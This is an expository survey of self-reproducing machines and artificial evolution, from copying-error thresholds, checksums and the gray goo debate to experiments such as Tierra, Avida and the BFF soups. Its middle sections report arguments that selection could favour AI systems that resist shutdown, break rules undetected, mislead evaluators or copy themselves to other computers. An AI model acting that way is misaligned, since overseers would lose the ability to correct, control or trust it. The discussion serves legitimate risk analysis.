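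The derivation's weakest assumption is that every bit matters. Some errors would be harmless and don't count towards the threshold, so a design that tolerates errors can beat one that has a larger advantage but does not tolerate them. Suppose two designs have descriptions of 2,000 symbols each and u is 0.001. The first has a tenfold advantage that any error destroys, which gives 10 × e^(−2), or 1.35. The second has only a sixfold advantage, but half its symbols can change harmlessly, so it wins with 6 × e^(−1), or 2.2. Harris calls this "survival of the flattest" and cites experiments on viruses that confirm it.

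### Copying too accurately for chance to matter

Digital machines can copy their descriptions so accurately that chance mutation practically stops. The usual method is a checksum, a short number that the parent computes from the whole description. The offspring recomputes the number from its own copy, and if the two differ, it discards the copy and requests another.

A checksum of k bits has 2^k possible values, so a randomly damaged copy has a 1 in 2^k chance of matching by luck. Suppose a population makes a billion copies and 1% of them are damaged. That leaves ten million damaged copies for the checksum to catch:

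| Bits in the checksum | Damaged copies expected to pass |
|---|---|
| 8 | About 39,000 |
| 16 | About 150 |
| 32 | 0.002 |
| 64 | 5 × 10^−13 |
| 256 | 9 × 10^−71 |

With 32 bits, the population would miss an error, on average, only once in every 400 times it made all billion copies. This adds little work, since the machines only have to repeat 1% of the copying.

The checking equipment is the weak point. If one parent in a million has a broken checker that approves everything, ten of the ten million damaged copies get through, however long the checksum is. If the offspring repeats the check on its own hardware, the chance that any get through falls to about one in 100,000, provided the two checkers fail independently. The worst case is a damaged copy that gets through without the instructions for building a checker, because mutations in all its descendants would then go unchecked.

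An error can also go undetected if a bit flips in the parent's memory and the parent then computes a new checksum, because the altered description will pass every later test. Each machine should therefore copy the original checksum to its offspring and never compute a new one.

The *Foresight Guidelines*, safety rules for molecular machines that Freitas and Merkle helped draft in 1999 and 2000, recommend encrypting a machine's description so that any copying error "will randomize its blueprint". Errors still happen, but they almost never produce the slightly different, working machines that selection needs. This requires a cipher in which one wrong bit scrambles the whole decrypted text, whereas in some common ciphers it would change only one bit. The method also fails if machines copy the decrypted description from their working memory.

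### Keeping control from outside

The guidelines also recommend safeguards that limit where and how often machines can reproduce. The most thorough is to broadcast the building instructions from outside. The machines store no description of themselves, so they have nothing to mutate and pass on, and they stop building when the broadcast stops. But anyone who takes over the transmitter controls every machine, and a mistake in the broadcast reaches all of them at once. A machine with enough memory could also record the instructions and replay them. The operators also have to stay in contact with the machines. Freitas and Merkle retell Philip K. Dick's story *Autofac* (1955), in which automatic factories go on consuming the Earth's resources after a war because the survivors cannot get a message through to them.

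A second safeguard is to make the machines depend on a vitamin part or artificial fuel that does not exist in nature, so the population can't outgrow its supply. This fails if the machines find a substitute or someone else sells the part or fuel to their operators. It is more likely to fail because engineers deliberately remove the dependence to save the cost of imports, as Metzger and colleagues propose for the Moon.

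Designers can also limit the number of generations. Each machine carries a counter, gives its offspring a counter set one lower, and cannot reproduce at zero. The number of offspring per machine needs a limit too, or the first machine could keep building forever. With ten generations and three offspring each, one machine leads to at most 88,573 machines, including itself. But if one copying in a million disables the counter, there is about a one in twelve chance that at least one machine escapes the limit.

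Such an escape is dangerous because selection favours it. A machine with a broken counter keeps reproducing after the others have stopped, and its descendants inherit the fault if the fault is in the description. The same is true of a machine that no longer needs its vitamin part. These limits therefore work much better with error checks, which make such a change unlikely to arise.

Freitas and Merkle conclude that designers can make self-reproducing machines "inherently safe", meaning unable to survive mutation or compete with living things for resources, and that the law should forbid all others. People's long experience with crops, livestock and microbes also reassures them, though that experience is mixed. Farmers have bred docile cattle, but weeds have evolved resistance to herbicides and bacteria to antibiotics.

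### How the fear of gray goo arose

The guidelines were partly a response to a fear that K. Eric Drexler started. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one copy took 1,000 seconds, a single machine would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler noted that they would run out of chemicals long before then. He also warned that tough, omnivorous machines could outcompete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust. He called this the "gray goo" problem to convey that the machines could win an evolutionary contest and still be worthless.

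The idea took up only a few paragraphs of the book, but the magazine *Omni* spread it the same year, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy made it famous in *Wired*. By 2003 it had reached the United States Congress. According to Freitas and Merkle, the House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-reproducing machines, but the final law provided only for a study of "molecular self-assembly".

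By 2004 Drexler had changed his mind about how to manufacture things with molecular machines. That year he and Chris Phoenix argued that machines that do not copy themselves are simpler and more efficient. They proposed a desktop factory in which conveyor belts connect specialised machines fixed in place. Each gray goo machine would have to move about, protect itself from its surroundings, carry its own description and a computer to read it, break down whatever it found and build from the results, all within a microscopic package. The factory would need almost none of this because it would receive purified chemicals, power and instructions. Drexler (2004) complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious issues such as strategic competition.

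Drexler's later argument shows that a manufacturer has no reason to build gray goo and that nobody is likely to build something so complicated by accident, but it does not show that gray goo is impossible. Freitas and Merkle include the warning that somebody could deliberately combine the necessary abilities, and that computer viruses show how much some hobbyists like the challenge of releasing something that copies itself.

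### Changes made on purpose

The error checks do not prevent deliberate changes. An engineer who improves a description issues a new checksum with it, and a machine that redesigns its own successor could do the same. Can selection act on such changes?

Machines redesigned by people can still evolve by selection in the minimal sense. Boudry and Friederich point out that Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variation comes from or who decides which variants reproduce. If several firms each redesign their robots, and the robots that sell best become the starting point for the next models, the robots vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates. Foresight does change the process. Designers can make large changes instead of small random ones, and they can copy a good idea from a rival, which organisms rarely do. They can also improve a machine during its life and pass the improvement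 on. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models how inheriting acquired improvements changes the speed of adaptation in AI.

In Harris's model, programs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each program receives. That amount is the program's fitness. The programs form a branching tree that never returns to an earlier program. Fitness need not rise in this model. If each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor happens to be slightly worse, there are no alternatives to select from and fitness may fall towards zero.

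Harris proves that if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants identical to itself, fitness will approach the highest level the programs can reach. The exact copying that prevents accidental evolution therefore makes deliberate evolution more dependable, because a good design survives while changes are tested in its relatives.

### Hendrycks's argument about AI

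Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will shape AI systems whatever their developers intend. He first argues that AI meets Lewontin's conditions: there will be many different AI systems; new ones will resemble old ones even without reproduction, because developers reuse code, data and training methods; and people will copy some systems more than others.

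He then argues that the winners will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. If a company can easily switch off one AI system but depends on another for its daily operations, the second is more likely to survive. Similarly, a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it may earn more and attract more imitators.

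Although people do the selecting, Hendrycks argues that competition leaves them little freedom to choose safe systems. A firm that rejects a more profitable but less safe system may lose its market to a firm that accepts it. He therefore sees no useful distinction between artificial and natural selection here.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich think this distinction is crucial. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding meets them too and has produced many gentle and obedient animals. Selfishness, they argue, typically results from blind selection, in which nobody controls who reproduces. In their view, Hendrycks establishes selection in the broad sense but draws a conclusion that follows only from blind selection.

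Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and feral once they do not. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. Competition does not always make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish airlines whose planes crash. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems competing for resources over many generations could be a grave danger.

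Their objection defeats the general inference from selection to selfishness, but it is less reassuring about particular traits, because breeders can select only for what they can observe. A crash is hard to hide, but an AI system that misleads its evaluators may look better than an honest one. Suppose evaluators score one system at 80, all for real ability, and another at 85, with 70 for real ability and 15 for appearing more useful than it is. They will choose the second and build on it. More generally, Harris proves that if deceiving the evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, selection will increase both. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement.

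This also weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies. They argue that a system would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where selfishness comes from. That is true of deliberate scheming, but the system that scored 85 needs only a habit that happens to impress people, not hidden aims. Breeders can also change a trait they are not selecting for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), a charge on the length of answers also made them less accurate.

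### Breeders and ecosystems

The dispute resumed in 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought they had exaggerated how close it is.

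Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can also go wrong, because people judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. Such failures are indeed easy to miss. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of missing the failure. As evidence of how close the threat is, they cite experiments in which AI agents copied themselves to other computers. The experiments show that agents can copy themselves, but this is weaker evidence because, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge, evolution did not produce this ability.

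They also appeal to the precautionary principle, saying that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That standard is too easily met, since it would let the most pessimistic expert decide every policy. Controlling reproduction can be justified without it, because control is much easier to keep than to regain.

At present, most AI development is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich observed that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by competing in the wild. AI now helps design its successors, but people still decide which systems to train and release. Open-weight models are an intermediate case. People still choose how to modify, combine and share them, but thousands of people can do so, and nobody controls the whole population.

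Szathmáry and his co-authors recommend that people keep absolute, centralised control over the reproduction of AI, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where he works. That is feasible for models that stay on a company's servers, but too late for those that people have already downloaded. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask instead for measurable signs that a particular deployment has become able to evolve, and want assessors to examine the whole system around a model. An agent that only makes exact copies of itself cannot evolve by selection. If it rewrites its instructions before copying them, and the copies that earn more money can pay for more copies, the population meets all three of Lewontin's conditions.

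## Experiments in which artificial self-copiers evolved

Self-copying programs have evolved inside computers since about 1990. Self-copying molecules have also evolved in test tubes, on a smaller scale. Engineers have evolved robots too, but the robots did not reproduce.

### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted a second example of evolution to compare with life on Earth. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which he placed one handwritten program. The program was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself. It found its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, and calculated its length from their positions. It then obtained a block of memory of that size, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and released the copy to run independently.

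Variation came from deliberate faults. The system flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, flipped others at random throughout the memory, and sometimes executed instructions slightly wrongly. Nobody scored the programs. Once the 60,000-instruction memory was 80% full, a "reaper" deleted programs to make room, generally starting with the oldest, but it deleted programs that made many errors sooner.

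Ray simulated a computer because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. His language had only 32 instructions, and programs found pieces of code by pattern instead of by exact address, so a random change was more likely to leave a program working. Simulation was also safer, since programs that evolved directly on real machines might become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

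A single flipped bit could produce a parasite. It made the marker for the program's copying routine look like the marker for the program's end. The altered program therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and left the copying routine out of its offspring. These offspring could not copy themselves alone, but Tierra allowed programs to run each other's code, so they used the copying routines of their neighbours. In Ray's runs, parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions, and other forms followed:

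- Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites, until a 51-instruction parasite got past their resistance.
- Hyper-parasites took over the processor of any parasite that used their copying routine, and made it copy them instead. They drove the parasites to extinction.
- Among the closely related programs that remained, some 61-instruction programs could copy themselves only when they were next to others like them.
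- Cheaters of 27 instructions got between these neighbours and captured their processors.

Parasites also helped preserve variety. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of self-copying program and switched off mutation. After 30 million instructions, eight sizes were left. When he repeated the run with a parasite present, 16 were left, including the parasite.

When the system gave every program the same processor time, selection favoured short programs, and the shortest that evolved to copy itself unaided had 22 instructions. In Ray's longest runs, which lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, the system favoured no program size. Programs about 80 instructions long dominated these runs for at least 178 million executed instructions, and in one case for 1.44 billion. Programs 400 to 800 instructions long then replaced them within one or two million executed instructions.

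Two communities died out soon after their dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate, and he suggests that the genomes "melted". This is consistent with the programs having crossed the error threshold, the error rate above which selection can no longer preserve a description. At his copying error rates, ignoring other faults, an 80-instruction program would be copied perfectly at least 92% of the time, but a 1,400-instruction program only 25 to 57% of the time.

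### Avida

Avida is a later system in which self-copying programs can get extra processor time by doing calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to test whether a complex ability can evolve through small random changes.

Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Copying introduced about 0.225 mutations per offspring on average. Each offspring took its parent's place on the grid or a neighboring one, killing any program already there. The runs lasted 15,873 generations, measured by the original program's copying time.

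Programs earned rewards for performing any of nine logic functions. The simplest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The language had only one logic instruction, which a program had to use at least five times to perform EQU.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
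| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve, but EQU never evolved when none of the simpler functions earned a reward. This was despite the populations rewarded only for EQU testing more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones, compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for every function.

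Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent in full. EQU appeared at the 111th change, and 18 of the earlier changes were harmful. The harmful change immediately before EQU appeared cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared. A designer who rejected every harmful change would therefore have missed this route.

Critics might say that the researchers rigged the result by rewarding the intermediate steps. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and the results from their third group of populations support this. But people chose the nine functions and their rewards, so Avida is more closely supervised than Tierra. It is still less like breeding than a standard evolutionary algorithm is, because nobody selected individual parents.

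### Evoloops

In 1999 Hiroki Sayama showed that patterns in a cellular automaton could evolve too. He derived his evoloops from Langton's loop, an 86-cell pattern that copies itself by sending signals down an arm. Langton's loops cannot usefully vary, and they clog the grid with dead loops. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024) explain in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* that Sayama revised the rule so that loops could survive collisions and damaged ones would dissolve.

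Variation arises when a growing loop runs into another, which may change the signals it passes to its offspring. The offspring then passes on the changed signals. Loops that reproduce faster fill the available space, even though the system doesn't score them. The rule contains no randomness, so the same starting pattern always leads to the same evolutionary history.

The loops evolved towards the smallest workable size. Later work found that they varied genetically much more than their shapes suggested, and that they kept evolving long after reaching that size. Sayama also made loops that protect themselves from other loops, which helped more species to survive, and other researchers made loops that exchange genetic information when they collide. But Sayama and Nehaniv report that in nearly all such systems, one or a few species eventually dominate.

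They also list evolution in a population of von Neumann's own machines as an unsolved problem. In 2011 Yinusa and Nehaniv changed the machine's tape by hand. Some changes produced dead offspring, some were harmless, and some led to more complex descendants. However, the machine cannot yet survive collisions with other machines like it, and nothing in its world makes such changes without outside intervention.

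### Copiers that arose from random code

Tierra, Avida and the original evoloops all started with a designed copier, but self-copying structures have also appeared without one. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) cites Nils Barricelli's early simulations, in which such structures emerged from populations of simple interacting elements. In 1996 Andrew Pargellis obtained self-copying programs from random ones in a system called Amoeba.

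Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, studied this on a larger scale. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. The language had ten instructions for moving along the program, changing a byte, copying a byte or repeating a step. In each round, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, then split the pair and returned both halves to the soup. The system did not reward copying or any other behavior.

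Self-copying programs took over in 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds, and did so about as often without random mutation. They took over within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so they were rarely present from the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most copiers arose because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

Whether copiers arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over in nearly all runs within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one kind of instruction, copiers never arose, although one that the researchers wrote often spread quickly. Their shortest SUBLEQ copier was 60 bytes long. A modified version of the language that allowed a 25-byte copier also produced none. The length of the shortest copier is therefore probably important, though the researchers doubt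 that it is the only factor.

Members of the same Google team later revised their account of how copiers arise. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that detects a self-copying program directly, instead of waiting for its copies to fill the soup. The test runs a program repeatedly beside random bytes and checks whether working copies keep appearing. They then compared interaction in the soup with simply generating programs at random:

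| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful value made common | 94,000 |

Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find copiers, although this comparison depends on someone tuning the random bytes to suit the language. Knierim and colleagues made small random changes to existing programs at a rate similar to the soup's. With untuned changes, they had to try hundreds of millions of programs to find a copier, but with the best-tuned changes they still needed fewer than the soup. Interaction is essential for the next stage, because a copier spreads by writing itself over other programs.

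Two studies from 2026 added tasks and energy to soups of this kind. They used 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided 524,288 programs among 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate. Programs that gave correct answers interacted more often, but they still had to evolve a way to copy themselves.

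The first successful copiers needed all 32 bytes, because each pair of instructions copied only two bytes. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later copiers used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This left space for calculation, and the number of solved tasks rose again. When the researchers removed that instruction from the language, the programs evolved a copying loop instead. In runs without tasks, this loop had not fully taken over after ten million rounds. The need to calculate therefore changed how the programs reproduced.

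The populations also solved fewer of the difficult tasks when they had to evolve their own copying than when the researchers built in perfect copying.

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) made every operation use energy and added an instruction for stealing energy from a partner. A fifth of any stolen energy was lost. Programs evolved to steal very little, even when they met partners at random and could not remember them. Jha and colleagues' explanation is that heavy stealing leaves a pair too little energy to finish copying. This is plausible, but in trials without mutation, the share of stealers did not fall steadily as thefts got larger. It was 31% when each theft took 16 units, 8% at 24 and 30% at 64. Jha and colleagues call the programs that do not steal "cooperative", but even these reproduce by overwriting their partners.

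### Molecules that copy and compete

Molecules can also evolve outside living cells, but experimenters have to supply most of what the molecules need. The experiments differ mainly in whether the experimenters supply finished parts, enzymes or cycles of heating.

In 2017 Nadrian Seeman, Paul Chaikin and colleagues at New York University reported self-copying tiles made by DNA origami, which folds a long strand of DNA into a chosen shape. The process resembles Penrose's linked columns. Loose tiles line up on a joined pair, ultraviolet light bonds them to each other, and heat releases the new pair. In 24 cycles the population grew about seven-million-fold, or by a factor of 1.93 per cycle, close to perfect doubling.

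To study selection, the group made two kinds of tile that copied at different rates depending on the acidity of the solution. The kind that copied faster at a given acidity took over. In 2021 the group added mutation by designing one kind of pair so that it occasionally produced another, faster-copying kind, which took over in about six generations. A version from 2023 folded as it copied, so it could reproduce a three-dimensional shape. These systems copied without enzymes, but they needed prefabricated tiles and repeated cycles of heat and light. Heredity was limited because the experimenters had designed every possible variant.

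In 2009, Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce of the Scripps Research Institute removed the need for heating cycles by using two RNA enzymes, each of which joins two shorter pieces of RNA to make the other. The population doubled in about an hour at a constant temperature, without proteins. England used this system to estimate the least heat that copying must release.

Lincoln and Joyce then let 12 such pairs compete for a shared supply of pieces. Enzymes sometimes joined pieces from different pairs, and some of the resulting combinations copied faster and came to dominate. The enzymes varied, passed on their differences and underwent selection without anyone choosing which ones to keep. But 12 versions of each half allow only 144 combinations, far fewer than the number of molecules in the tube, and the experimenters had to keep supplying the pieces.

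An RNA enzyme that could copy any sequence from small pieces would have far more room to vary. In 2026 researchers at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge reported a 45-unit RNA enzyme that can make both its complementary strand and a copy of itself from three-unit pieces. The two reactions are separate, and the yield is about 0.2% after 72 days. The enzyme copies each unit correctly about 94% of the time, so about 6% of full-length strands would be free of errors. At that error rate, even if a sequence had a tenfold advantage over its mutants, selection could preserve it only up to a length of about 38 units, slightly shorter than the enzyme.

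Proteins copy much more accurately. In 2024 a group led by Christophe Danelon reported the evolution of self-copying DNA inside lipid bubbles, as a step towards synthetic cells. The DNA carried genes for two virus proteins that copy it. Within ten rounds, the population accumulated mutations that helped it to multiply. In one version of the experiment, the researchers removed the DNA after each round, amplified it with heating cycles and put it into new bubbles. In another version they skipped these steps. In both versions they supplied the ribosomes and enzymes that turned the genes into proteins, so the DNA encoded only a small part of the machinery it needed.

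A Japanese group led by Norikazu Ichihashi used similar supplies to evolve an RNA that carries the gene for its own copying enzyme. Shorter RNAs that had lost the gene appeared and used the enzymes that others made, much like Tierra's parasites. The population eventually contained several coexisting lines of hosts and parasites. In both the RNA and Tierra's computer programs, a copier could use another's machinery and become shorter by leaving out its own.

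### Robots that evolved without reproducing

In 2015 Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida reported experiments with a "mother" robot, an arm that glued plastic cubes, some containing motors, into small moving robots. A camera measured how far each offspring travelled, and a computer kept the best designs, altered or combined them, and sent new ones to the arm. Five experiments, each lasting ten generations, produced a total of 500 robots. The best robots of the last generation were about twice as fast as the best of the first.

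The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, run by British and Dutch universities, developed a more elaborate version in which a 3D printer makes a body and a robot arm attaches ready-made parts such as wheels, sensors and a controller. The robot practises moving before it is evaluated. Designs tested in simulation can be combined with designs tested as real machines.

In both projects, an outside computer stored the descriptions, introduced the variation and chose the parents, while the offspring built nothing. Evolution could have continued from the stored designs and scores even if someone had thrown away each robot after its test. Such experiments are a form of breeding, although they avoid a problem with simulation, where designs often exploit errors in the simulated physics. *More Recent Developments* notes that physical machines that copy themselves need so much time and such specialised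 surroundings that significant evolution is still a distant prospect.

### How the experiments compare

| System | Builds its own parts | Inherits variation | Selected without a judge | Still producing novelty at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | No, it writes copies into supplied memory | Yes | Yes | Occasionally, between long stable periods |
| Avida | No, as in Tierra | Yes | Partly, since people set the rewards | Little once programs could perform every rewarded function |
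| Evoloops | Yes, from blank cells | Yes | Yes | Minor variants, with few dominant species |
| Random-code soups | No, they overwrite existing programs | Yes | Yes, except where people added tasks | New ways of copying for a time |
| DNA tiles | No | Yes, between designed types | Yes, in conditions that people set | No |
| Lincoln and Joyce's RNA | No, it joins supplied pieces | Yes, in 144 combinations | Yes | Only new combinations of the same pieces |
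| DNA in lipid bubbles | Only its copying proteins, with supplied machinery | Yes | Yes | Unknown after ten rounds |
| Mother robot | No | Only in an outside computer | No | Unknown after ten generations |
| Autonomous Robot Evolution | No | Only in an outside computer | No | Not shown |

Only the evoloops have a yes in each of the first three columns. Building is unusually easy in their world because a signal can turn a blank cell into any part the loop needs. No physical system in the table both builds its own parts from raw materials and evolves.

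### Why evolution levels off

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and increasingly complex kinds of things. According to *More Recent Developments*, no artificial system comes close to the open-ended evolution of living things. After an initial burst of change, artificial systems tend to reach a more or less stable state.

A self-copier with no other task gains most by becoming shorter and faster. That improvement has a limit, as the 22-instruction programs in Tierra and the smallest evoloops show. Rewarding other tasks gives programs more ways to succeed, but a fixed list offers no new rewards once they can perform every task on it. In the line of descent that Lenski and colleagues traced, programs could perform all nine rewarded tasks by the 306th of 344 changes. Later changes could make them faster but could not earn a reward for a new task.

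Descriptions must also be able to get longer. Cicala and colleagues say the 32-byte limit was one of the things that restricted what their programs could do. The deaths of Ray's longest programs suggest that removing such a limit isn't enough unless copying also becomes more accurate.

Perhaps these experiments are too small and too short. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would complete Avida's 15,873 generations in about seven months, and Avida's population of 3,600 is tiny by bacterial standards. Life on Earth has had billions of years and vastly more individuals. If so, the same systems might continue to innovate when run for long enough on much larger computers.

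In the Z80 experiments, however, a large population was not enough by itself. When Cicala and colleagues gave an entire population of 524,288 programs a single polynomial, the programs solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks across separate runs, all of them simple. Dividing the same number of programs among 32 tasks worked much better, provided that about one pairing in twenty could join programs from different groups. A program that had solved an easy task could then become the starting point for a harder one. Completely separate groups solved only the simplest class of polynomials, and too much mixing also made the harder tasks less likely to be solved. Rewarding partly correct answers did not make up for a lack of exchange between groups.

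This agrees with the result in Avida, where the hardest function never evolved without rewards for simpler ones. Both experiments suggest that a supply of intermediate problems matters more to evolution than a strong reward for solving the final one. In nature, other organisms provide many of these problems, as the parasites did in Tierra. But parasites did not keep Tierra innovating forever. Sayama and Nehaniv say that changing the environment may not work indefinitely either, and nobody yet knows how to build a world that keeps producing new problems.

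### Disputes over measurement

Ray claimed in 1991 that Tierra showed open-ended evolution. He meant that it produced structures he had not designed or foreseen, and its parasites meet that definition. Later researchers also required novelty that never stops and complexity that keeps rising, and Tierra does not meet that standard. Much of the disagreement about whether anyone has achieved open-ended evolution comes from this change in the definition.

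In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed a statistical test for unbounded evolution. It tracks how long new components, such as genes or species, persist and spread, and compares the results with those from a similar population without selection. Evolution counts as unbounded if significant new components keep appearing without slowing down. In 2001, Alastair Channon reported that Geb, a simulated world he had created, passed the test. Many researchers concluded that the test was too easy, because Geb did not seem to produce anything like the variety found in living things.

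Sayama and Nehaniv describe a similar problem with 2017 studies that reported open-ended evolution in cellular automata. One of the studies used Bedau's measures. The patterns grew more complicated, but the researchers did not look for self-reproducing individuals that vary and compete, and complicated behaviour can continue for a long time without natural selection.

The measure in *Computational Life* has a different weakness: it can rise without the programs themselves becoming more complex. It takes the information per byte expected from the byte frequencies alone and subtracts the information per byte in the soup's compressed form. Random bytes score about zero, and a soup full of identical programs scores high because it compresses well. The measure is therefore good at detecting a takeover, but many copies of one random, useless string would also score high. *Tapes Together Strong*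 uses the same measure as evidence of complexity, so that evidence is weaker.

All these measures also depend on what the observer counts as an individual. *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Evolutionary Systems* (2009) points out that loops in a cellular automaton evolve only relative to some way of identifying them, since the automaton's rule refers only to cells. An observer who classifies loops by size may see evolution stop at the smallest size, while one who classifies them by their genetic signals sees it continue.

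Sayama and Nehaniv suggest checking whether an evolving world becomes steadily harder to compress or to predict by any shortcut. This test wouldn't require choosing a list of traits in advance, but it would still need a way to exclude noise, because random bytes are the hardest to compress.
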